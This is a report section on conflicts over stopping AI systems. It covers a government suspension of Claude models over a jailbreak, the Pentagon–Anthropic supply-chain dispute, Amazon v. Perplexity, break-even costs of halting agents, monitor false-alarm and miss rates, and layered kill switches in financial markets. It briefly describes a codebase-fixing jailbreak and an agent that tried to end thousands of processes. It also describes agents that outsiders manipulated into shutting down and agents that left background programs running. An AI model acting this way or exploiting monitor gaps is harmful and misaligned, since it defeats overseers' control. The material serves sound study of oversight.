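Once OpenAI, Hugging Face and the Australian government knew what OpenAI's agents had done, none of them wanted the activity to continue. In other cases, one party wants to stop or block an AI system and another wants it to keep running. Three such conflicts are well documented: one between a government and a developer, one between a deployer and its developer, and one between a platform and an agent builder.

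### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government intervened on 12 June 2026. Perez explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, classifiers (programs that screen requests) diverted any that involved cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic lifted some safeguards in Mythos 5 and gave that model only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

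According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Its bar on foreign nationals applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown, and that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone only because it could not sort its users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need nationality-based controls. Such controls would have let American customers keep using the models. They would also make this kind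 of directive less disruptive, so a government might issue one more readily.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic received only verbal evidence of it. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and found that other public models could discover them without a bypass.

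Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set out in statute.

The government's side is harder to assess because, as Perez notes, the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. One could argue for it that a bypass matters more when the model behind the safeguards is more capable, and that Anthropic itself had restricted the less guarded version. Anthropic also expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would defeat the safeguards across a wide range of requests. The main question was whether this technique could unlock anything that other models didn't already offer.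 Anthropic said it had seen no sign of that, and the government disclosed no finding to the contrary.

Most customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Few of them had probably come to depend on it in the three days since its release, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The stop was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but it also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to defend against them. These defenders may have lost more than other customers, because an ordinary public model would have refused some of the work for which they needed Mythos 5.

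Access returned in stages. The New York Times reported on 26 June that the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos. Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after training a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. The restart therefore depended on both the government, which controlled the restriction, and Anthropic, which had to build the fix. Perez observes that current laws on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of staged, evidence-based return.

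The quick fix suggests that the government had found a real weakness, but also that Anthropic might have repaired it while the model stayed online. No independent body weighed these possibilities before the stop took effect. Under H.R. 9917, any review would also come after the stop.

A government can also delay a model's release without issuing an order. In the same month, OpenAI, under protest, delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary agreements with the developers. The executive order on AI signed a week before the Fable directive stated that it did not authorise mandatory approval of new models.

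### The Pentagon's fear of a shutdown

Earlier in 2026, the same government had the opposite worry, that Anthropic might stop a model the military needed. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the disagreement developed.

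In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said the Pentagon had other vendors and that they would never hold a veto over it.

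Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk, which excludes a company from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, even as a subcontractor. He had earlier announced a broader ban on any military contractor doing any business with Anthropic.

Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, provided the rationale in a memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. In a filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government added that the company might do so if it felt someone was crossing its "red lines".

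Michael's main example was an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this to press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

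Michael also objected that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later said that at a December 2025 meeting, the company had said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to a prohibited use. This is a more substantial complaint than the executive's question, because a commander who needs permission by telephone depends on someone answering, even if the vendor cannot turn the model off.

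Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) answered the fear of a shutdown by stating that once the company's model was installed in classified Pentagon systems, Anthropic had no access to it, could not see how staff used it and had no technical means to disable or alter it. Only the contract prohibited certain uses, so Anthropic had the authority to object to them but could not prevent them.

The court in California found that this evidence had not been rebutted. Anthropic cannot update an installed model the way a software company patches a program. It has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving. Claude Gov includes a monitor that records risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

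The government changed its argument during the lawsuit. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. The government eventually told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". It now feared that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a new version before delivering it.

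A developer that cannot switch off today's model can still train the next one to refuse certain tasks. Something similar happened by accident in 2025, when safeguards in the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem. Refusals built in during training can therefore interrupt a customer's work without anyone deciding to stop it at the time, but the customer can test for them before installing a new version.

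Any vendor of AI models could deliver a bad update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That risk was therefore a weak reason to single out Anthropic, unless its refusal to accept the contract terms showed that it was more likely to deliver such an update. Anthropic's brief argued that the refusal showed the opposite, because a saboteur would have accepted the terms quietly.

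### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and set aside the designation before her. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
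|---|---|---|
| Statute | A procurement law dating from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Is a hostile motive needed? | Yes, because the law targets covert acts | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
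| Narrower measures | The Pentagon never seriously considered them | The secretary could choose a clean break |

The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower statute, as Bot Mutiny reports, so the rulings are partly compatible. They differ more directly over why the Pentagon acted and how much to defer to it. The D.C. Circuit had already declined to suspend the designation in April, after weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference during an active military conflict. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes that order.

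The appeals court also gave less weight to what Anthropic could do after installation. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". On this view, a vendor can deny a function just by building the next version to follow its published restrictions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the statute as covering deceptive, intentionally subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

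CCIA, a trade association for technology companies that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a law against espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government, opposed the earlier decision in California. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he argued that a company embedded in military systems should not keep a "private veto" over lawful operations.

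Thayer's objection is strongest when a vendor can interrupt an operation without warning. It is weaker when the vendor has only a contractual limit that the customer knowingly accepted, because the customer can plan around the limit or buy elsewhere. But the ruling may discourage developers from keeping any right to restrict a government's use of their models. That would leave fewer parties with the authority to object when a government uses an AI system dangerously.

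The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

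### A shopper's permission and a shop's refusal

The furniture maker's agent depends on the marketplace as much as on the model. If the furniture maker gives the agent its marketplace password but the marketplace forbids agents, the furniture maker's permission conflicts with the marketplace's ban. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerns this conflict. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant that can sign in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things on request.

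Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in California in November 2025, under federal and state laws against unauthorised computer access. It alleged that Perplexity's Comet browser presented its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that Perplexity had evaded a technical block and ignored demands to stop. Amazon argued that agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision on whether to admit them. Perplexity replied that a user's assistant should have the same permissions as the user, and accused Amazon of bullying a competitor to protect its advertising business.

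In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending a full decision. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the injunction on hold later that month. By then, neither court had finally decided whether a user's permission is enough.

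American courts have faced versions of this question for about 25 years. The older disputes were mostly about scraping, the automated copying of information from websites.

| Case | What the outside company did | Who had given permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay v. Bidder's Edge (2000) | Copied auction listings with about 100,000 requests a day | Not eBay, though anyone could view the listings | The court ordered Bidder's Edge to stop |
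| Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016) | Used members' accounts to reach their contacts | The members | Access became unlawful after Facebook refused it in writing |
| hiQ v. LinkedIn (2017–2022) | Copied public profiles to predict which employees might quit | Not LinkedIn, though the profiles were public | The court first ordered LinkedIn to let hiQ in, but hiQ later lost on contract grounds |

In the eBay case, the judge treated the servers as private property and the automated requests as trespass. Bidder's Edge accounted for less than two percent of eBay's traffic, but he reasoned that others would copy it if he let it continue. California's highest court later narrowed this theory by requiring actual harm to the computer system. A shopping agent that loads a few pages for one customer would be unlikely to cause such harm, so Amazon has a better chance under the computer access laws.

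Facebook v. Power Ventures is the closest precedent. Power Ventures' users had willingly shared their accounts, but the Ninth Circuit held that the company also needed Facebook's permission once Facebook had told it to stay out. The court compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The friend's consent doesn't oblige the bank to let that person in. This reasoning favours Amazon in the dispute over Comet.

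Perplexity's best argument is that Comet runs on the user's own device, so the user is the one entering the account, using a better browser. Few people would say that a browser needs Amazon's separate permission to fill in a saved password. But the user's actions are harder to distinguish from the software's when the browser also chooses the product and places the order. Even if a court accepted Perplexity's view, it would still have to decide whether a shop may set terms for how its customers use their accounts.

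The hiQ case initially went the other way because anyone could see the profiles without a password. The Ninth Circuit doubted that a company could use a law against breaking into computers to keep someone away from public pages. But in 2022, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. An agent that only compares prices on public pages therefore has a better legal position than one that signs in to buy, but it may still face a claim for breach of contract.

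### When one party demands that the system continue

In each of these disputes, the initial outcome depended more on who controlled a component than on who had the better argument. Anthropic complied with the June directive within hours, even though it thought the evidence was poor, because the two models were controlled by Anthropic or by partners who followed its instructions. The Pentagon could keep using Claude during the winter dispute because the model was already on systems that Anthropic couldn't access. Courts can correct such outcomes later, but Judge Lin's ruling came six months after the designation and the hiQ case lasted five years.

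A party that wants a system to keep running is at a disadvantage when several others can stop it. If a judge ordered only the developer to keep serving the furniture maker's agent, the marketplace could still suspend the account. American injunctions generally bind the parties to a case, their agents, and others who know of the order and act in concert with them. The order probably wouldn't bind a marketplace that suspended the account for its own reasons.

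The hiQ case shows that a court can forbid one party to block a system. In 2017, the trial judge ordered LinkedIn to remove its technical barriers to hiQ's software, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the order twice. hiQ had persuaded both courts that it would go out of business before the trial if LinkedIn kept it out. The order did not restrict anyone else, including whichever companies hosted hiQ's software. The case concerned the copying of public profiles, so the courts did not have to consider what LinkedIn should do if the software began to cause serious damage. A similar order protecting an AI agent would need an emergency exception so that a firm that noticed a danger could act without first asking a judge.

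The US government also demanded continued service in February. When Hegseth announced in a post that he was cutting ties with Anthropic, he declared that the company would keep providing its services for up to six months. President Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the transition. Three days before the post, Hegseth had raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to fill orders for national defence. Judge Lin noted the contradiction in treating a company as essential to national security and, within days, as a threat to it.

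Nobody tested whether Anthropic had to obey. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, and an installed model could keep working with little help from the company. The transition was slow for other reasons. According to Scientific American, Claude ran on top of existing software in tightly controlled parts of a classified environment, where staff had come to rely on it and would have to remove each integration separately.

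A demand to keep an AI system running would be harder to satisfy when the developer serves the model over the internet, because the developer must keep its own servers running and someone else with authority over it may want it to stop. Suppose a hospital obtained a court order requiring a developer to keep the hospital's scheduling agent running, and the government then barred the model's use on security grounds. The developer could not obey both orders. Unless someone settles in advance which order takes precedence, the developer will probably obey the one with the heavier penalty.

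## What it costs to stop an agent wrongly

A firm that notices a warning sign in an agent doesn't know whether the agent is dangerous, so it has to weigh the damage a dangerous agent would do against the losses from halting a harmless one. The firm has less to go on than a developer that receives two conflicting orders and can at least compare the penalties.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that stopping a harmless agent causes a loss of C, that stopping a harmful one prevents a loss of L, and that the agent is harmful with probability p. On average, a stop prevents a loss of pL and causes a loss of (1 − p)C. Stopping is worthwhile when pL is larger than (1 − p)C, that is, when p is larger than C/(C + L).

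If the furniture maker's agent could do $1 million of damage, and halting it needlessly would cost $10,000 in late orders and staff time, the break-even probability of damage is 10,000/1,010,000, or about 1%. The company should therefore stop the agent if it sees a 2% chance of that damage, even though the stop will usually turn out to have been unnecessary.

These costs also help in choosing between the voting rules discussed earlier. With two reviewers, letting either one stop the agent added about six false stops for each extra danger caught. Six false stops cost $60,000 and the danger would have cost $1 million, so letting either reviewer act is better than requiring both to agree. With four parties, letting any one stop the agent added about 150 false stops for each extra danger caught. Those cost $1.5 million, so requiring two parties to agree is better unless the danger would have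 cost more than that.

If the developer can stop one customer's agent only by withdrawing the model from 1,000 such customers, a mistaken withdrawal costs $10 million, and the break-even probability rises to 10/11, or about 91%. The developer should therefore wait until it is nearly sure, even when the same evidence justifies the furniture maker in acting almost at once.

Even 91% is usually too low a threshold for the broad stop, because the rule counts C only when the alarm is false. If one agent is harmful and the other 999 are not, those 999 customers lose $10,000 each even when the alarm is right. The broad stop would then cost $9.99 million to prevent $1 million of damage, which isn't worthwhile even if the harm is certain. The 91% threshold is right only for a danger that, if real, would make the model useless to all 1,000 customers anyway. But if a fault in the model would lead each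 of the 1,000 agents to do $1 million of damage, the threshold falls back to 1%.

### Narrow and broad stops

A narrow stop costs less when it is wrong, so it is justified at a lower probability of harm. If blocking a single purchase costs $100, the furniture maker can justify doing it at a 0.01% chance of harm. It makes sense to start with the narrowest stop that would contain the harm and widen it as the evidence grows. Blocking one order achieves little against an attacker who holds the agent's credentials, though, and the damage grows in the time it takes to find that out.

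A party that has only a broad stop will hesitate to use it, and its own figures will justify the hesitation. Giving that party a narrower stop may improve safety more than giving another firm a broad one. The classifiers in Fable 5, for example, are a much narrower stop than the model's withdrawal in June. According to UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, the classifier Anthropic added before restoring the model wrongly flags more routine coding work than its predecessor did, but a customer whose harmless request is flagged gets an answer from a weaker model and keeps working.

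Shared credentials can make a stop broader than intended. JetStream Security's white paper *The JetStream AI Kill Switch* (2026) describes the usual problem, in which several agents sign in with one secret key, so revoking the key for one of them cuts off every workflow that uses it. If the purchasing agent shares a key with nine harmless agents, each of which costs $10,000 to interrupt, the company loses an extra $90,000 whether or not the alarm is right, and the break-even probability rises from 1% to about 10%. JetStream sells a product that gives each agent its own revocable access, so it has an interest in stressing the problem. A company can get much of the same benefit by issuing separate keys.

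Even a justified stop can be too broad. In a forum post, *WORD OF CAUTION* (2026), a Google Cloud customer admits breaking Google's terms while testing OpenClaw, a program for running agents, with Google's Gemini model. Google froze the whole account within twelve hours, on 31 March 2026. The customer also used the account for a marketing department's data and lost access to the backups stored there.

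### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses a single probability, but each party has its own estimate. The marketplace sees an order ten times the usual size, while the furniture maker knows it has just won a contract to fit out a hotel. A phone call could settle the matter at lower cost than a stop. The rule also compares stopping now with never stopping, so it leaves out the option of holding the order for an hour while somebody checks.

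The party that decides whether to stop an agent rarely bears the costs. A cloud host that would lose $200 in fees by wrongly suspending the furniture maker, but pay $100,000 in claims if the agent did damage, would suspend it whenever the chance of damage was above 0.2%. A developer that would lose a $50,000 contract by stopping the agent, and bear only $50,000 of the damage, would wait until the chance reached 50%. A company bearing all the costs itself would stop the agent at 1%, so the host would act too readily and the developer too late.

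The rule gives very little guidance on catastrophic losses. If an agent could do $10 billion of damage, a $10,000 stop is worthwhile whenever the probability of that damage is above one in a million. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, and almost any agent with access to dangerous tools might exceed that threshold. The average loss is also a poor guide for a firm that a single loss would bankrupt, since the firm may sensibly pay more than that average to avoid the risk.

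### Wrongful suspensions

Cloud hosts and model developers have wrongly cut off whole companies. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, a financial technology firm. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reported that staff relied on Claude's integrations and saved conversations for their daily work. Anthropic's email didn't identify the rule Belo had allegedly broken, and the company could appeal only through an online form. Belo got its access back after 15 hours and was told the suspension had been a false positive. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) classifies the suspension as an AI incident because it disrupted the business.

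There may be similar cases that Anthropic has not acknowledged. index.vn relays one customer's account of a US agricultural technology firm that lost all 110 of its Claude accounts on the same day and was still waiting for an answer to its appeal 36 hours later. A suspension can also make it harder to correct the mistake. According to Boing Boing (2025), Google Cloud restricted the account of SSLMate, a small company that manages website security certificates, in May 2024. The founder could not sign in to find the information that Google's support staff needed to help him. Google partly restored the account, then suspended it again.

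The best-documented case is Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. Google Cloud suspended its production account on 19 May 2026 as part of an automated action against many accounts. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) put Railway's users at three million and found no public explanation from Google. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reported that the suspension followed suspicious activity, but Railway maintains that Google suspended it incorrectly.

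Each of these companies lost more than an agent, and none of the accounts gives the cost of the interruption. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) quotes an estimate from Splunk, which sells monitoring software, that downtime can cost $15,000 a minute, or $900,000 an hour. At that rate, a stop that takes an hour to reverse would need at least a 47% chance of preventing a $1 million loss to be worthwhile. Most companies surely lose far less, but the range suggests that an outsider could badly misjudge C.

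### Halting in the middle of a task

In *Incident Report*, Railway's engineers Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) describe a stop whose damage lasted much longer than the stop itself. Their monitoring detected failures at 22:10 UTC, and Google restored access to the account at 22:29, but the outage continued until about 06:14 the next morning.

Restoring the account did not restart what had been running in it. The storage disks were not all ready until 23:54, and the network didn't carry traffic again until 01:38. Engineers then held back new software releases so that the backlog would not overwhelm the system. Meanwhile GitHub, the code repository that many of Railway's customers use, received so many interrupted requests at once that it began limiting Railway's connections, and the limit blocked some customers from signing in. A firm may therefore greatly underestimate C if it bases the estimate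 on how quickly it can lift a suspension.

An AI agent can also interrupt other work by mistake. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which the company's coding agent tried to end processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated monitor blocked the commands. Otherwise, the losses would have included any training progress the staff had not saved.

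People also stop agents wrongly. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make agents fail in a live laboratory. One owner saw what looked like an endless exchange between two agents, panicked and took one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. When the researchers later set up a real loop deliberately, it ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units in which developers bill for text. That many tokens cost little, so it would have been better both times to wait and find out what was happening.

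Some of those agents had also started background programs with no end point. Shutting down such an agent can leave its programs running unsupervised.

### Stop commands from the wrong person

The agent that shut itself down for a stranger was one of those in the laboratory. It had refused that person's earlier requests, and several other researchers had tried to impersonate its owner and failed. The agent therefore often judged correctly who was in charge, but one mistake was enough for the stranger to take control.

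Shapira and colleagues report two other false stops that outsiders caused. One person kept complaining to an agent about a real privacy mistake until it agreed to leave the server and stopped serving people uninvolved in the dispute. The agent's owner reversed this with one message. Another outsider induced an agent to try to shut down other agents. The researchers were looking for weaknesses in early prototypes and did not measure how common they are, so the cases show only that such failures can happen.

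Every additional party that can stop the agent brings more people whose identity somebody must verify. Where any one party can stop the agent alone, an attacker needs to steal only one account. If four firms each give ten employees this power, and each account has a 0.5% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one of the forty is about 18%, compared with 5% for ten accounts.

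Strict identity checks reduce this risk but slow down genuine stops. The break-even rule suggests making the check stricter as the harm a mistake would do increases. A system could accept weak proof of identity for a ten-minute pause, and demand much stronger proof before anyone shuts the agent down permanently or deletes its data. It would also need to limit repeated pauses, because an attacker could otherwise use them to keep the agent stopped. In either case, the sign-in system should do the check rather than the model, because a stranger could persuade the model to accept a false identity.

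### How often monitors raise false alarms

The best measurements are of monitors that block single actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an automatic mode in which a second model reviews risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests on 10,000 real actions from employees' work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

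The review has two stages and blocks an action only if both flag it. The fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Requiring two firms to agree to a stop creates the same trade-off. The test included only 52 dangerous cases, so the true miss rate of the two-stage review could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

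At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a task of 100 actions has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. Ending the task each time would make the agent nearly unusable for long work. Claude Code instead refuses the one action and lets the agent look for a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to a single retry. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total, it turns to the user, or ends the program if no user is present. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement for the company's programming agent, Codex, which interrupts the agent's current turn after three consecutive refusals or ten in the last fifty reviews.

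Dangerous actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor's alarms are mostly false. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, Anthropic's measured rates imply about 48 false alarms for every correct one, so an action that sets off an alarm has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. That would be enough to justify a stop that costs the furniture maker $10,000 and could prevent a $1 million loss, but not nearly enough to justify withdrawing a model from 1,000 customers.

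Performance also depends heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that varied how specific the user's instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Of 253 actions, the system wrongly blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones and missed 81% of the dangerous ones. Part of the gap arises because many of those actions never reached the reviewing model. Ambiguous instructions are also harder than everyday work, so the 0.4% is probably closer to what a typical user experiences, and the 19.8% to what happens when the user's authorisation is unclear.

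Asking a person to confirm each action is an unreliable safeguard. In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers rejected plainly dangerous commands only 13.6% of the time, while an automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered at least 50 prompts rejected only about 5%. OpenAI concluded from its work on a code-review tool that people bypass safeguards that raise too many false alarms, so it accepted that the tool would miss more faults in return for fewer false alarms.

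These figures come from tests. Field data on false stops of whole agents appear not to exist, and the numbers that companies do disclose measure something else:

- Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic's internal monitors flag one or two in every thousand records of agents' work, about 100,000 a week. People review about 50 of those.
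- According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's internal monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, over tens of millions of records. Many came from deliberate tests.
- Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it examines. Its false alarms therefore can't much exceed 1% of them, but the figure doesn't separate mistaken refusals from correct ones.
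- Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. Users filed 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans.

Anthropic's ban figures come closest to a record of wrongful stops, but they aren't enough to calculate a false-stop rate. About 3% of appeals succeeded, though many people with a good case may never have appealed, and nobody outside Anthropic can check the appeals it rejected. Calculating the rate would also require the number of harmless accounts that Anthropic didn't ban.

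### Fallback providers

A company can limit the harm from a wrongful stop by arranging a second model supplier. *First Take* (2026), from the research and advisory firm Gartner, urges companies to build agents that can switch models, because an agent written for one vendor's service fails as soon as that vendor goes offline. It also warns that customers and insurers will ask what happens if a vendor has to shut down. Its immediate subject was H.R. 9917, the federal kill-switch bill. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) notes that members of Congress introduced two more bills in September on controlling AI systems.

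A fallback's value depends on how often the company expects to need it. If a wrongful stop would cost $10,000 and is expected once in ten years, a perfect fallback is worth at most $1,000 a year. At the same frequency, a company that would lose $7 million in an eight-hour outage could justify spending $700,000 a year. A second supplier also makes stops by other parties less costly. If it cuts C from $10,000 to $1,000, the break-even probability falls from 1% to 0.1%, and a developer or host has less reason to hesitate.

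The furniture maker could keep a fallback from defeating a justified stop by making the program's response depend on the reason for the interruption. If the developer withdraws a model from everyone, the program can switch to the fallback automatically. If the developer refuses only this agent, the program should wait until a person finds out why, and staff can order hinges by hand in the meantime.

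A second supplier may also share a weak point with the first. Railway ran customers' software on Google Cloud, on Amazon's servers and on its own machines. The software outside Google kept running after the suspension, but the directions for reaching it came from a system hosted at Google. When the stored copies expired, customers' sites became unreachable everywhere. Railway had tested the system against the loss of several machines, Khanduri and De Arkland write, but it had not prepared for the loss of the account that held them all.

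Keeping two AI services ready can duplicate some work, as Tom's Hardware points out. Belo's staff had their conversation histories and integrations in Claude, and a contract with another developer would not have restored them. The replacement model may also make different mistakes, so the furniture maker would have to test its agent, and the limits on what it can buy, with both models.

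## Layered kill switches in financial markets

Stock exchanges and brokers have long dealt with automated systems that several firms can stop. Computers generate much of the trading, and each order passes through a chain of firms, each of which can halt some of that trading. Regulators have investigated the worst failures and published minute-by-minute accounts, including which controls worked. No comparable record exists for deployed AI agents.

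### The path of an order

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 50,000 shares. It sends the order to a broker, whose trading algorithm splits it into small orders and spreads them over several exchanges during the day. Each exchange matches the orders it receives with sellers. A clearing house then guarantees the trades, so the buyer doesn't lose out if a seller goes bankrupt. Only certain firms, called clearing firms, deal with the clearing house directly, and they take responsibility for the trades of the brokers that use them.

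The table shows what each party can stop in the United States. The entries for exchanges and clearing are based mostly on *Market Structure Risk Controls*, a 2021 report by DTCC, which owns the main American clearing house for shares.

| Party | What it can block or cancel | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | New orders, before they reach an exchange | An order would exceed a credit or capital limit, or looks like a mistake |
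| Exchange, acting on one firm | The firm's new orders and those still waiting for a match | The firm exceeds a preset limit, or uses the exchange's kill switch itself |
| Exchange, acting on one stock | All trading in the stock | The price moves too far too quickly |
| Clearing firm | Trading by a broker whose trades it guarantees, by instructing the exchange | The broker's position grows larger than the clearing firm will accept |
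| Clearing house | Nothing directly, but it warns its members | Trading passes a limit set in advance |

Kill switches in financial markets mostly affect orders that haven't yet been matched. Exchanges can cancel completed trades only under fixed rules for clearly mistaken prices, so a firm that trades by mistake usually has to close the position with offsetting trades.

### Who must hold the switch

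Before 2011, some American brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's own identifier. When it adopted Rule 15c3-5, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) warned that such a broker might not know about the trading and would have no way to control it. The SEC gave the example of an algorithm that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If it malfunctioned for two minutes before anyone noticed, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

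Rule 15c3-5 requires the broker to check every order before it reaches the exchange. The broker must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be errors. It must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control", although it may assign particular ones to a customer that is also a registered broker and is better placed to make them. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the checks comply with the rule.

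The SEC thus named a first responder, which the European AI Act does not do. It chose the firm whose identifier is on the order because that firm is already legally responsible for everything traded under that identifier. Some brokers had simply accepted their customers' assurances that someone was checking the orders, and the word "exclusive" in the rule ended that practice.

The European Union requires more parties to have a kill switch. In 2016, the European Commission adopted two technical standards that require a "kill functionality". RTS 6 applies to trading firms, and RTS 7 applies to exchanges and other trading venues. Under RTS 6, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

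Under RTS 7, a venue must be able to suspend a member on its own initiative or at the request of the member, its clearing firm or the regulator. The clearing house can also request a suspension if its rules provide for this. The venue must also be able to cancel a member's orders when the member is technically unable to do so. The law therefore requires a redundant stop, with the venue as the member's backup. Perez found nothing similar in the forty AI instruments he surveyed.

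### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Rule 15c3-5 had applied to the firm for just over a year when a software error cost it $461.1 million in a single morning. In *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, Wagner (2012) took this figure from Knight's own accounts.

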